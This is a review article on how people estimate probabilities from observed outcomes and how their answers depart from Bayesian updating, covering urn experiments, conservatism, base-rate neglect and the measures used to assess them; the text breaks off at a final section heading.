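# How people estimate probabilities from observed outcomes, and how far they depart from Bayesian updating

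## The Bayesian benchmark and how departures from it are measured

Psychologists and economists have long studied how people estimate an unknown probability from observed outcomes. In a typical experiment, the experimenter draws coloured chips from a container or flips a possibly biased coin, then asks the subject what the outcomes imply about the underlying probability. Probability theory determines the answer a perfect reasoner would give with the same information, so the experimenter can measure how far the subject's answer is from it, and in which direction.

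Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, began this line of work with his students in the early 1960s. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), the final report of a three-year project for the United States Air Force, describes how his group compared people's reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, which they took as the standard of correct reasoning. Many dozens of experiments followed. According to *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), most appeared in psychology journals between 1964 and 1973, and economists took up the method only after David Grether adopted it in 1980.

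Most of these experiments use a Bernoulli process, a series of independent yes/no outcomes in which "yes" has the same probability p each time. Examples are flips of a biased coin and draws from an urn in which the experimenter puts each chip back before drawing the next.

Experimenters use such a process to set people two kinds of task. In one, people estimate what share of the chips in a box is red. In the other, they infer which of two boxes with known contents a sample of chips came from. Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach drew this distinction in a 1967 review of research on people as intuitive statisticians. The two tasks require different calculations, and people make different errors on them.

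### Estimating a proportion

Suppose a coin with an unknown probability p of heads lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. A Bayesian starts with a prior, her belief before seeing the data, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p. She multiplies each value's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed flips if that value were true, and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, her belief after seeing the data. The likelihood of any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails is p⁷(1−p)³, which is about 0.00098 for p = 0.5 and about 0.00222 for p = 0.7. The flips therefore multiply the odds of p = 0.7 against p = 0.5 by about 2.3.

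With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average of the posterior after h heads in n flips has a simple form:

estimate = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

This average is also the probability that the next flip lands heads, and it is the single number with the smallest expected squared error. For 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 8/12, or 0.667. For 70 heads in 100 it gives 71/102, or 0.696. The same formula, rearranged, explains why both numbers fall short of 0.7:

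estimate = [n / (n + 2)] × (h / n) + [2 / (n + 2)] × 0.5

The Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the sample proportion and the midpoint of the prior, where the midpoint counts as much as two flips. The prior therefore has a noticeable effect after ten flips and very little after a hundred. A subject who answers 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 is exactly right, even though that answer is closer to the middle of the scale than the sample proportion of 0.7. A pull towards the middle is a bias only when it is stronger than the evidence warrants, as it would be if the same subject still answered 0.667 after 70 heads in 100.

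The calculation depends on the prior, and a subject may bring a different one into the laboratory. Someone who expects coins to be nearly fair, as firmly as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, should answer 57/110, or 0.518, after the same ten flips. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?* adds that confidence in a coin's fairness depends entirely on which alternatives the observer will consider, and that evidence for fairness builds up very slowly. For example, if an observer starts with even odds between an exactly fair coin and a coin with an unknown p, all values equally likely, the odds for the fair coin are only about 8 to 1 after 100 flips with exactly 50 heads, and about 25 to 1 after 1,000 flips with 500 heads.

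Researchers define the Bayesian benchmark as the estimate of a reasoner who knows what the experimenter told the subject, saw what the subject saw, and applies Bayes' rule exactly. It is a fair standard only if the subject knows the prior. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2016), in *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment*, therefore told their subjects that the computer chose the hidden probability at random from all values between 0 and 1.

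### Inferring a source

Edwards illustrated the other question with two urns of poker chips. In one, 70 percent of the chips are red and 30 percent are blue. In the other, 30 percent are red and 70 percent are blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, 8 red and 4 blue. The task is to estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

There are now only two hypotheses. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other:

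posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the draws under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Each red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to be drawn from the mostly red urn as from the other urn, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 29.6 to 1 and the posterior probability is 0.967. Most people answer about 70 or 80 percent.

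Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. On this scale a red chip adds 0.847 and a blue chip subtracts 0.847, so the 8 red and 4 blue chips add up to 3.39, the log odds of 0.967. The amount by which one chip moves the log odds is the signal strength. In a symmetric task like this one, the share of the majority colour, which researchers call the diagnosticity, determines the signal strength. With urns of 60/40 instead of 70/30, a chip moves the log odds by only 0.405.

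Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters. In Benjamin's example, drawing 2 red chips out of 2 is exactly as strong evidence as drawing 51 out of 100, though few people feel that it is. In estimation, by contrast, the proportion matters most, and the number of draws determines how closely the estimate should follow it.

The Bayesian benchmark for the same 12 chips thus depends on the question. If the chips come from one box of unknown composition, the benchmark for the share of red is 9/14, or 0.643, slightly less extreme than the sample proportion of 0.667. If they come from one of the two known urns, the benchmark probability that it is the mostly red urn is 0.967. A subject who answered "two thirds" to both questions would be a little too extreme on the first and far too moderate on the second.

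Subjects who judge between two sources usually revise their beliefs too little. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, pointed to three early experiments in which subjects instead saw draws from a source whose proportion could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and stated their belief as an interval or a whole distribution. Their answers were close to optimal or too extreme. An exception came from Edwards's group, whose subjects estimated another continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution, and gave intervals wider than the Bayesian ones. However, those subjects found the task unfamiliar and their answers varied a lot.

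### Three yardsticks

In an estimation task, a researcher can compare the subject's answer with the true probability, the sample proportion, or the Bayesian benchmark. These three are nearly equal after a long run of outcomes from an unchanging process. They differ more after a short run, or when the hidden probability changes from time to time, and then the choice of comparison can change how well the subject seems to have done.

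Estimates are most often compared with the true probability. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the average estimate minus the true probability. The weakness of this definition is that even a perfect reasoner can be biased. With a uniform prior and ten flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the Bayesian estimate averages 0.833, and nobody could do better without knowing more about the coin. Tong and colleagues derive a similar result for a mind that stores a probability as a noisy internal signal and then decodes that signal optimally. Its estimates are still off on average, in ways that depend on the prior, the ends of the scale and where the signal is most precise.

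The sample proportion is the right standard when the question is about the sample itself, such as what share of the dots on a screen was black. It is a poor standard for the hidden probability because it ignores sample size, so 7 heads in 10 flips and 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips give the same value.

Khaw and colleagues made this comparison with data from 11 subjects. Each subject watched ten sessions of 1,000 draws of red and green rings from a virtual box and kept a slider at their current estimate of the share of green rings. After every draw, there was a 0.5 percent chance that a new box, with a new share, replaced the old one without warning. The researchers fitted straight lines relating the subjects' estimates, the benchmark and the truth. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would mean perfect agreement on average.

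| Average of | Given | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects' estimate | True probability | 0.085 | 0.850 |
| Bayesian benchmark | True probability | 0.052 | 0.893 |
| True probability | Subjects' estimate | 0.087 | 0.803 |
| Subjects' estimate | Bayesian benchmark | 0.034 | 0.955 |

The limited evidence justifies most of the subjects' apparent timidity. Their estimates had a slope of 0.850 against the true probability, but even the ideal observer's slope was only 0.893. Measured against the ideal observer's estimates, the subjects' slope was 0.955, much closer to 1.

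The remaining row of the table gives the average truth for each estimate, and by this comparison the same estimates are too extreme. When subjects put the slider below 0.3, the true share was on average higher than their estimate, and when they put it above 0.65, it was on average lower. For the ideal observer, the slope of the average truth against the estimate would be 1. Khaw and colleagues explain the pattern by random error. If subjects report the Bayesian estimate plus some noise, part of every extreme report is noise, and the truth will tend to be less extreme. Researchers who report only one of these comparisons can therefore find that estimates in the same data are too extreme or not extreme enough, so interpreting any result in this field requires knowing which quantities were compared.

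### Bias, variability and order

A subject's answers can miss the benchmark through bias, variability, or both. Suppose two people each see 7 heads in 10 flips on two occasions, and the benchmark is 0.667. One answers 0.60 both times, which is a bias of −0.067 with no variability. The other answers 0.567 and then 0.767. These answers average 0.667, so they have no bias, but each misses by 0.1, a larger error than the first person's. In general, the average squared distance from the benchmark is the square of the bias plus the variance of the answers.

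To separate systematic bias from random variation, an experimenter has to show the same person the same evidence more than once. Khaw and colleagues did so in 20 of their 110 sessions, always on different days, and found no sign that anyone recognised the repetition. Each person's estimates rose and fell roughly together across the repeats but often differed substantially. A fixed rule of thumb could not produce these differences, because it would give the same estimate for the same draws. Studies without repeats cannot separate bias from random variation directly, and pooling many subjects can also hide bias, because opposite biases can average out.

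If the process is stationary, meaning that p stays fixed, the Bayesian answer depends only on the counts, not on the order of the outcomes. Seven heads followed by three tails gives 0.667, and so does three tails followed by seven heads. A subject who answers differently in the two cases departs from the benchmark, even if the average of the two answers is correct. If p may change along the way, recent outcomes deserve more weight and the benchmark itself depends on order. Whether a subject's answers count as Bayesian therefore depends heavily on what the subject believes about the process. A person who suspects that the coin may have been swapped will look irrational to an experimenter who knows that it was not.

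### Slopes in log odds

For inference tasks, early psychologists used the accuracy ratio, which is the subject's posterior log odds divided by the Bayesian posterior log odds. A ratio of 1 matches the Bayesian answer, and a ratio below 1 means the subject updated too little. In the two-urn example, the Bayesian log odds are 3.39. A subject who answers 70 percent has log odds of 0.847 and a ratio of 0.25, in effect treating a surplus of four red chips as a surplus of one. A subject who answers 80 percent has a ratio of 0.41.

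The ratio magnifies small differences near certainty, so a subject who says 0.99 when the Bayesian answer is 0.999 scores only 0.67. It can also fail when the priors are unequal. If the prior favours the blue urn by 70 to 30 and a single red chip is then drawn from a 70/30 pair, the Bayesian log odds are exactly 0 and the ratio is undefined. Even when the ratio is defined, unequal priors mean that a value below 1 could come from misuse of the chips or of the prior.

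Grether's regression separates the two. In Benjamin's notation it reads:

log posterior odds = constant + c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds + error

The likelihood ratio and prior odds are the correct values, and the posterior odds are the subject's. For a Bayesian, c and d both equal 1 and the constant is zero. A value of c below 1 means underreaction, in which the subject moves the estimate less than a Bayesian would on the same evidence, and a value above 1 means overreaction. A value of d below 1 means base-rate neglect, in which the subject gives the prior too little weight when combining it with new evidence.

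Benjamin stresses that the sizes of c and d matter, as well as the balance between them. Suppose a person has c = d = 0.5, so that she weighs evidence and prior in the correct proportion to each other. She starts from a prior of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayesian updating gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. She takes the square root of both numbers, multiplies 2 by 2, and stays at 0.8. A person can therefore underreact to evidence and neglect base rates at the same time, though writers often present these errors as opposites. With equal priors d drops out, so an experiment that uses them can isolate errors in using the evidence.

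Benjamin treats c and d as descriptions of behaviour, not fixed traits of a person, because c changes with the number of chips and with their diagnosticity. The regression needs particular care when evidence arrives piece by piece and each new prior is the subject's own last report. If d is below 1, an early signal loses weight every time a later one comes in. For example, with the 70/30 urns, c = 1 and d = 0.8, a person who sees red and then blue puts the probability of the red urn at 0.458, and a person who sees blue and then red puts it at 0.542. A Bayesian would put it at 0.5 in both cases. People's actual order effects do not always fit this pattern. The last report also contains random error, and a regression that does not account for it can misestimate both weights. Benjamin reports that Markus Möbius and colleagues corrected for this error in 2014 and got results similar to those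 of the ordinary regression.

Researchers still use this approach. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a regression on subjects' previous log odds and the latest signal gave a weight on the earlier belief significantly below 1 and a weight on the signal significantly above its Bayesian value. The same people therefore let old beliefs fade and overreacted to new information. Weights from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) follows Grether in weighting priors and likelihoods separately, but in its formula the total weight on the prior is the sum of two parameters.

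Estimation tasks have a close relative of Grether's equation, the linear log-odds model. If R is the subject's report and B the Bayesian benchmark, then

log odds of R = a + b × log odds of B + noise

The constant a shifts all reports up or down, and the slope b describes how the subject uses the scale. When b is below 1, reports lie too close to the middle, which researchers call conservatism. They also use that word for beliefs that stay too close to where they started. When b is above 1, reports lie too close to 0 or 1, which is called repulsion. For example, if the benchmark is 0.9 and a is 0, a subject with b = 0.7 reports 0.82 and one with b = 1.3 reports 0.95. The size of the noise measures variability, which an accuracy ratio for a single answer cannot measure. In a two-urn problem with equal priors, no constant and no noise, the accuracy ratio, Grether's c and the slope b are equal.

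Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, fitted the model to their ring data. Log odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so they recoded every report of certainty as 0.01 or 0.99. The slope depended on which reports they included, because subjects left the slider alone after most draws. With all reports included, the pooled slope was 0.985, close to the undistorted value of 1. When they kept only the moments at which a subject moved the slider, it was 1.155, a clear repulsion. The model doesn't explain why the slope takes the value it does, and Tong and colleagues call it "primarily descriptive".

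### Paying for honest reports

All of these tools assume that the number a subject reports is the number the subject believes. Experimenters try to secure this with a scoring rule, a payment that depends on the report and on what then happens. The most common is the quadratic rule, which Khaw and colleagues applied to each draw:

reward = 1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 for a green ring and 0 for a red one. A person who believes that green has probability p and reports r expects to earn p[1 − (1−r)²] + (1−p)[1 − r²], which equals 1 − p(1−p) − (r−p)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers expected earnings otherwise. The person therefore expects to earn the most by reporting p, whatever p is.

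Reporting the Bayesian estimate pays only slightly more than reporting something close to it. A report that is off by 0.1 loses 0.01 points. Khaw and colleagues paid 2 cents a point, so being off by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 draws would cost a subject 20 cents. Their subjects scored on average 2.5 percent less than the Bayesian, or roughly 40 cents a session. With so little at stake, some carelessness would be reasonable. Still, money appears to have some effect. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards, in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), found that subjects learned more and differed less from one another when payoffs were involved.

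The rule also relies on subjects caring only about their expected earnings. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a maximum payment of 100. Someone who believes that an event has probability 0.75 and reports 0.75 receives 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it does not, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 brings 75 for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse person will report 0.5, and a less risk-averse person will still shift their report somewhat towards it. These reports are indistinguishable from conservatism. One remedy is to let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money.

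Paying subjects also cannot show what scale they think in. Edwards's group had some subjects mark probabilities on an evenly spaced scale and others give odds, either aloud or on a logarithmic scale. Those who gave odds were less conservative, but still clearly conservative. Some of the gap between subjects' answers and the benchmark may therefore arise when they turn a belief into a number, a possibility Du Charme set out to test.

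### The delta rule

The benchmark describes a perfect reasoner. Much of the later literature compares people with simpler rules as well, and the best known of these is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is again 1 or 0, and λ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a person whose estimate is 0.5 moves to 0.55 after a head and then to 0.495 after a tail. The person has to remember only the current estimate. Each outcome starts with a weight of 0.1 and loses a tenth of its remaining weight with every later flip, so its influence decays exponentially.

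The Bayesian estimate for a fixed coin with a uniform prior follows an equation of the same form as the delta rule, except that the fraction shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is 1/(n+2) at the nth flip, or a third at the first, a twelfth at the tenth and about a hundredth at the hundredth. The fraction in the delta rule stays at λ, so the estimate of a person who follows it keeps fluctuating however long the run, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when p is 0.7 and λ is 0.1. Their estimate also depends on the order of the outcomes. With the same λ and a starting estimate of 0.5, seven heads and then three tails lead to 0.555, while three tails and then seven heads lead to 0.696. The fluctuation and the order dependence are both errors if the coin never changes. When the hidden probability can jump without warning, old outcomes do go out of date, and a rule that forgets them can come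 close to the best available estimate.

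## Urns and poker chips: people revise too little

Edwards's group began with a task far more complicated than drawing from urns. Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, showed subjects dots on a simulated radar screen with twelve sectors. The process that produced the dots could be in any of four states, and displays gave the probability of a dot in each sector under each state. After every dot, the subjects estimated the probability of each state. Their estimates were consistent, but too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones, often by a wide margin.

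A task that showed people 48 probabilities might have been too hard, so the group looked for the simplest one that still required people to revise an opinion. Edwards included the resulting experiment in his Air Force report. Five male students, paid by the hour, saw ten bookbags holding 100 poker chips each, mostly red in some bags and mostly blue in others. The experimenter told them how many bags were of each type and whether the majority colour made up 60 or 70 percent of the chips. He then picked one bag and showed them 20 draws from it, one at a time, and they revised their estimate after each. Each student did this 24 times and was never told which type of bag the chips had come from.

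Simplifying the task helped only a little. When the Bayesian probability was above 0.999, students typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. The researchers also calculated what mix of chips would have made each student's answers correct. For the 70/30 bags, four of the five students answered as a Bayesian would if the majority colour made up only 50 to 56 percent of the chips. For the 60/40 bags the range was 50 to 59 percent, so these four barely distinguished between the two kinds of bag.

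Phillips and Edwards modelled people as raising the likelihood ratio to a power below 1, which is Grether's c. Treating a 70/30 bag as a 55/45 bag corresponds to a power of 0.24. In Edwards's example of 8 red and 4 blue chips, an answer of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy ratio of 0.32, as if each chip were about a third as strong as evidence as it really is.

Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate conservatism. Phillips compared a control group, which received no payoffs, with three groups whose payoffs depended on their estimates through a logarithmic, quadratic or linear formula. All four groups were conservative, but the logarithmic and linear groups were more accurate than the control group. The quadratic group was less accurate, which Edwards could not explain. The linear group's improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning because a linear formula rewards exaggeration. It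 pays in proportion to the probability a person gave to the correct answer, so anyone who thinks one bag even slightly more likely earns the most, on average, by claiming to be certain of it. This incentive would offset conservatism even if the person's beliefs did not change.

### Urn composition and sample size

In the three experiments of *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards found that people underreacted more when each chip was more diagnostic. Neither the prior nor the number of chips drawn affected how much people underreacted. Later work supports the finding on diagnosticity but not the one on sample size. Benjamin found nine papers that varied the sample size and held everything else fixed, and in all nine, people underreacted more to larger samples.

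In a study published in 1972, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards to participants. In one deck, two thirds of the cards carried one mark and one third carried another. In the other deck, the proportions were reversed. Different groups judged samples of different sizes, all with the same proportion of marks.

| Sample | Bayesian probability | Median answer |
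|---|---|---|
| 4 against 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 against 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 against 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

When Kahneman and Tversky changed the decks to five sixths and one sixth, the median answer was 70 percent for all three samples. People seem to have reported roughly the sample proportion. Similarly, when Edwards asked for odds in a 60/40 problem, seven of ten students gave the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen.

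Other subjects do take some account of sample size. Dale Griffin and Tversky (1992) used four samples that each had a surplus of three: 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. With their 60/40 urns, the correct answer is 0.77 for all four samples, but the median answer became less extreme as the sample grew.

Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers on symmetric two-urn problems. With equal priors, subjects' log odds rose by only 0.20 (standard error 0.06) for each unit of Bayesian log odds. The slope was 0.38 in experiments that paid subjects for accuracy. Subjects underreacted even after a single chip, with an average accuracy ratio of 0.70, or 0.86 in the seven problems with payment. The ratio fell by about 0.1 for every ten percentage points added to the majority colour's share.

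For a Bayesian with equal priors, the log odds are the product of the sample size, the surplus of one colour as a share of the sample, and the signal strength of one chip. Benjamin estimated the power to which subjects in effect raise each quantity, which is 1 for a Bayesian. His estimates were 0.85 for the surplus share, 0.41 for sample size and 0.39 for signal strength, so people respond mainly to the proportion of colours in the sample. Doubling a sample without changing its proportions doubles the Bayesian log odds but multiplies the subjects' log odds by only about 1.3.

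The error can also reverse when the evidence is very weak, and Edwards's group already knew that subjects overreact to nearly worthless data.

### Misperception, misaggregation and response bias

Edwards and his colleagues considered three explanations for why people revise too little. People may misjudge how diagnostic the evidence is (misperception), combine several pieces of evidence badly (misaggregation), or form reasonable beliefs but avoid extreme answers (response bias).

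Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards tested misperception in 1968 with 24 students. The students first solved two-urn problems with samples of three, five and eight chips, then estimated how often an urn of known composition would produce each possible sample. Their estimates were about right for three chips, too evenly spread for five, and more so for eight. Someone with such beliefs overestimates how often a mostly blue urn produces mostly red samples, so a mostly red sample seems weaker evidence against that urn. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to each student's own estimates, the results almost matched the students' answers to the two-urn problems. Gloria Wheeler and Lee Roy Beach found a similar match that year in the bets of 17 students.

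These studies are small, and misperception doesn't easily explain why people on average underreact even to a single chip. Anyone who knows that 70 percent of an urn's chips are red presumably also knows that one draw has a 70 percent chance of being red.

Edwards favoured misaggregation. Part of the evidence came from experiments in which subjects supplied their own probabilities for each piece of evidence and still revised less than those probabilities implied. Benjamin raises two objections. Subjects may be unsure of the probabilities they state, or state them with error, in which case applying Bayes' rule to those numbers gives the wrong benchmark. They may also not regard the pieces of evidence as independent, though the calculation assumes they are. Edwards's group also found that subjects were about equally conservative whether they judged all the data afresh or added one new item to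 their previous estimate. This fits misaggregation poorly, because adding one item should be easier if combining evidence is the difficulty.

Edwards nevertheless based a practical proposal on misaggregation. People would judge how strongly each item of evidence bears on each hypothesis, and a computer would combine the judgments with Bayes' theorem. He intended the system for military command, where he expected conservative commanders to respond too slowly. He continued the work under a second Air Force contract and wrote its final report, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*.

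Du Charme defended response bias as the explanation. In his experiments with normally distributed signals, subjects were almost exactly Bayesian when the correct log odds were between −1 and 1, and too moderate beyond that range. This pattern alone would make underreaction look worse for larger samples and more diagnostic urns, because both produce more extreme correct answers. But the answer scale cannot fully explain the underreaction. In a comparison of scales that Mary Ann Price Swain ran with Edwards, students who divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities gave each chip between 0.15 and 0.31 of its correct weight. The weights were still only 0.31 for spoken odds and 0.35 for odds on a logarithmic scale.

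The four samples with a surplus of three have the same correct answer, so people who only shrank extreme answers would respond to all four in the same way. Griffin and Tversky's subjects gave different responses, so reluctance to be extreme cannot explain all of the underreaction. Benjamin concludes that all three explanations have some support and that researchers still need experiments to measure how much each contributes. Random error in how people process evidence may be another cause.

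### Doubting large samples

In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to estimate the chances of different percentages of heads in 10, 100 or 1,000 flips of a fair coin. For all three numbers of flips, the median subject thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance of getting between 45 and 55 percent heads. That is close to the true figure of 1 in 4 for 10 flips, but for 1,000 flips a result in that range is almost certain.

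Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2014), in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, turn this finding into a theory of underreaction. Under the law of large numbers, the proportion in a random sample approaches the true proportion as the sample grows. Their "non-believer" knows that an urn is 70 percent red, but she predicts a sample as if every chip were drawn from an urn with a temporary red share, itself drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of 0.7. A parameter ψ sets how closely the temporary shares cluster around the true one. An infinite ψ would make her a Bayesian, and the economists estimate that it is between 7 and 15. When she draws conclusions from a sample, she applies Bayes' rule correctly to these mistaken expectations.

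With one chip, the temporary shares average 0.7, so her estimate is exactly right. For Edwards's 8 red and 4 blue chips, the model gives 0.83 when ψ is 10 and 0.78 when ψ is 7, close to the answers people give. It also reproduces the neglect of sample size. With 70/30 urns and a ψ of 10, she estimates 0.82 after drawing 2 red chips out of 2, but only 0.54 after drawing 51 out of 100. The Bayesian answer is 0.84 in both cases.

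Her confidence also has a limit. For symmetric urns, an unlimited sample moves her beliefs only as far as a representative sample of ψ chips would move a Bayesian's. With 60/40 urns and a ψ of 10, starting from even odds, she ends at 0.69, the Bayesian belief after 6 chips of one colour and 4 of the other. If she had started with odds of more than 2.25 to 1 in favour of the wrong urn, she would still favour it after an unlimited sample. With 80/20 urns she reaches 0.9998, so the limit matters most when the urns are similar.

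The theory seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 argument that people believe in a "law of small numbers", meaning that they expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from. Someone who believes this underestimates how often a balanced urn produces an unbalanced sample, and therefore concludes too quickly that the urn is unbalanced. The two ideas differ most clearly in their predictions for different sample sizes.

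| Chips in the sample | Law of small numbers | Doubt about large samples | Average accuracy ratio in Benjamin's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Correct | Correct | 0.70 |
| Two to six | Revises too much | Revises slightly too little | 0.52 to 1.06, depending on size |
| Many | Roughly correct | Revises far too little | Well below 1 |

People may hold both beliefs. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid subjects for accuracy in two experiments and found signs of each. Subjects exaggerated the chance that short runs of coin flips would be balanced, and they underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to even. Their beliefs about ten flips were nearly right overall, though adults put the chance of exactly five heads at 28 percent and students put it at 32 percent, when the true chance is 25 percent. Benjamin thinks people expect too little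 variation in samples smaller than about ten and too much in larger ones, but he calls the evidence on small samples scant. Neither belief explains why people underreact to a single chip.

### Base-rate neglect

Tversky, who had trained under Edwards, lectured on conservatism in Kahneman's graduate course in 1968–69. Kahneman objected that people in everyday life commonly jump to conclusions from very little data. Kahneman and Tversky's best-known evidence for this view is a 1973 study, which Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) discuss in *Base-Rate Neglect*. Subjects read a short description of Jack, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged the probability that he was an engineer and not a lawyer. One group learned that the description came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

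Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for Jack's description, but whatever it is, the odds in the first group should be 5.4 times those in the second. Across Jack's and four similar descriptions, the groups' answers averaged 55 and 50 percent, an odds ratio of only 1.2. If 50 percent was right for the second group, the first should have said 84 percent.

Kahneman and Tversky found that subjects gave the base rate when they had no description to go on. When they read a deliberately uninformative description of a man called Dick, the median answer in both groups was 50 percent. Later studies have replicated the Dick result only some of the time. In *Fooling Yourself*, presenting the problem as a story increased the share of participants whose beliefs returned to 0.5 after an uninformative signal.

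Bar-Hillel (1980) showed that people neglect base rates even without vivid descriptions. In her version of a problem by Kahneman and Tversky, 85 percent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 percent green, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time identifies the cab in an accident as green. The probability that it was green is 41 percent. About a tenth of her respondents came close to that, and 36 percent answered 80 percent, the witness's accuracy. In another version, the witness only heard an intercom, which most green cabs and few blue ones had. This information was as general as the base rate, and the neglect nearly vanished. She concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and ignore what seems less relevant.

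Researchers still dispute how general base-rate neglect is. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use low base rates and that Koehler contested the error's universality in 1996. People rarely ignore the base rate completely, but they often underweight it, even in poker-chip experiments. In Benjamin's pooled data, subjects gave the prior 0.60 of its correct weight, and 0.43 in experiments with payment. Five experiments that varied the prior found that subjects underused it, and two found that they overused it.

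*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) associates base-rate neglect with updating too much and conservatism with updating too little. This contrast comes largely from the problems researchers use. Edwards's urn example has equal priors, so neglecting the base rate would not change the answer. In the cab problem, the prior and the witness point in opposite directions, so giving the prior too little weight looks like trusting the witness too much. If someone gives the witness 0.70 of the correct weight (Benjamin's average for a single signal) and the prior 0.60, she arrives at 48 percent, above the correct 41 percent, even though she underreacts to the witness.

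Griffin and Tversky also used a problem in which the prior and the evidence favoured the same urn. Their subjects started with a 90 percent prior on one of two 60/40 urns and learned the result of ten draws.

| Draws favouring the likelier urn | Bayesian probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 of 10 | 98% | 85% |

Five out of ten is no evidence either way, so the answer of 60 percent reflects the prior alone and implies that subjects gave it about a fifth of its correct weight. If they gave the prior the same weight in the other two rows, they gave the evidence 0.54 and 0.82 of its correct weight, and so underused both. Even after seeing supportive evidence, they were less confident than they should have been before seeing it. Reluctance to give extreme answers would also lower all three numbers, but it cannot explain why people say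 60 percent here when they readily give higher numbers elsewhere.

### Does feedback help?

Feedback sometimes improves people's answers without improving their reasoning. In 1975, Michael Donnell and Du Charme told subjects the correct probability after each of 60 problems. The underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. But when the subjects then got a new type of problem that untrained people usually get right, they overreacted, apparently because they had learned to give more extreme numbers. In an earlier experiment with 200 trials, Martin and Gettys detected almost no learning. Intensive teaching may do more. Strub (1969) found that students with 114 hours of training in probability came much closer to the Bayesian answers than untrained students.

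Base-rate neglect is also hard to correct. Goodie and Fantino (1999) concluded that extensive training with explicit feedback reduces but does not eliminate it. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) found that it persisted even when subjects had ample opportunity to learn from feedback. They argue that people with a wrong model of the problem are confident in their first answers and so pay little attention to the feedback.

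### Differences between people

An average accuracy ratio can hide large differences in how much people revise. Among Swain and Edwards's 15 students, the weight given to a chip ranged from 0.15 to 0.76 of the correct weight. In several later experiments, a third to a half of participants did not change their estimate at all after a given signal.

Mahmoud El-Gamal and Grether (1995) tried to sort people by the rule they follow. Their experiment was based on one that Grether published in 1980, in which subjects watched draws of six balls and decided which of two bingo cages they came from. In Grether's version, two thirds of the balls in cage A were of one kind, against half in cage B. If the prior probability of cage A is one third, a Bayesian chooses A only when at least five of the six balls are of that kind. Someone who relies on representativeness, choosing the cage the sample resembles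 most, chooses A with only four, because four out of six matches A's proportion. A conservative subject, who gives the prior too much weight, might choose A only with all six. Because these rules lead to different choices, El-Gamal and Grether could use a statistical procedure to find the few rules that best explained everyone's choices and to assign each person to one.

In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the choices of 257 students from four California universities and 79 from the University of Wisconsin, along with data from an experiment by Holt and Smith. They agree with El-Gamal and Grether that Bayes' rule is the best single description of people's choices. But they also find that a significant share of subjects rely too much on the sample or too much on the prior, while the best group is nearly Bayesian.

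They measure performance by efficiency, the subject's chance of choosing the right cage divided by the Bayesian's chance. Human subjects scored above 96 percent. Mistakes in close cases barely lower efficiency, so the figure somewhat overstates how well people do. With Grether's cages and equal priors, even a Bayesian is right only 67 percent of the time, so someone who flips a coin has an efficiency of 75 percent. Subjects also only have to say which cage is more likely. A person who thinks the probability is 0.75 when it is 0.97 still chooses the more likely cage every time, so people can be almost perfectly efficient and still underreact as much as Edwards measured. Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to several versions of ChatGPT, whose efficiency rose from well below the human level to almost 100 percent within a few generations.

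## Weak and strong signals: when people revise too much

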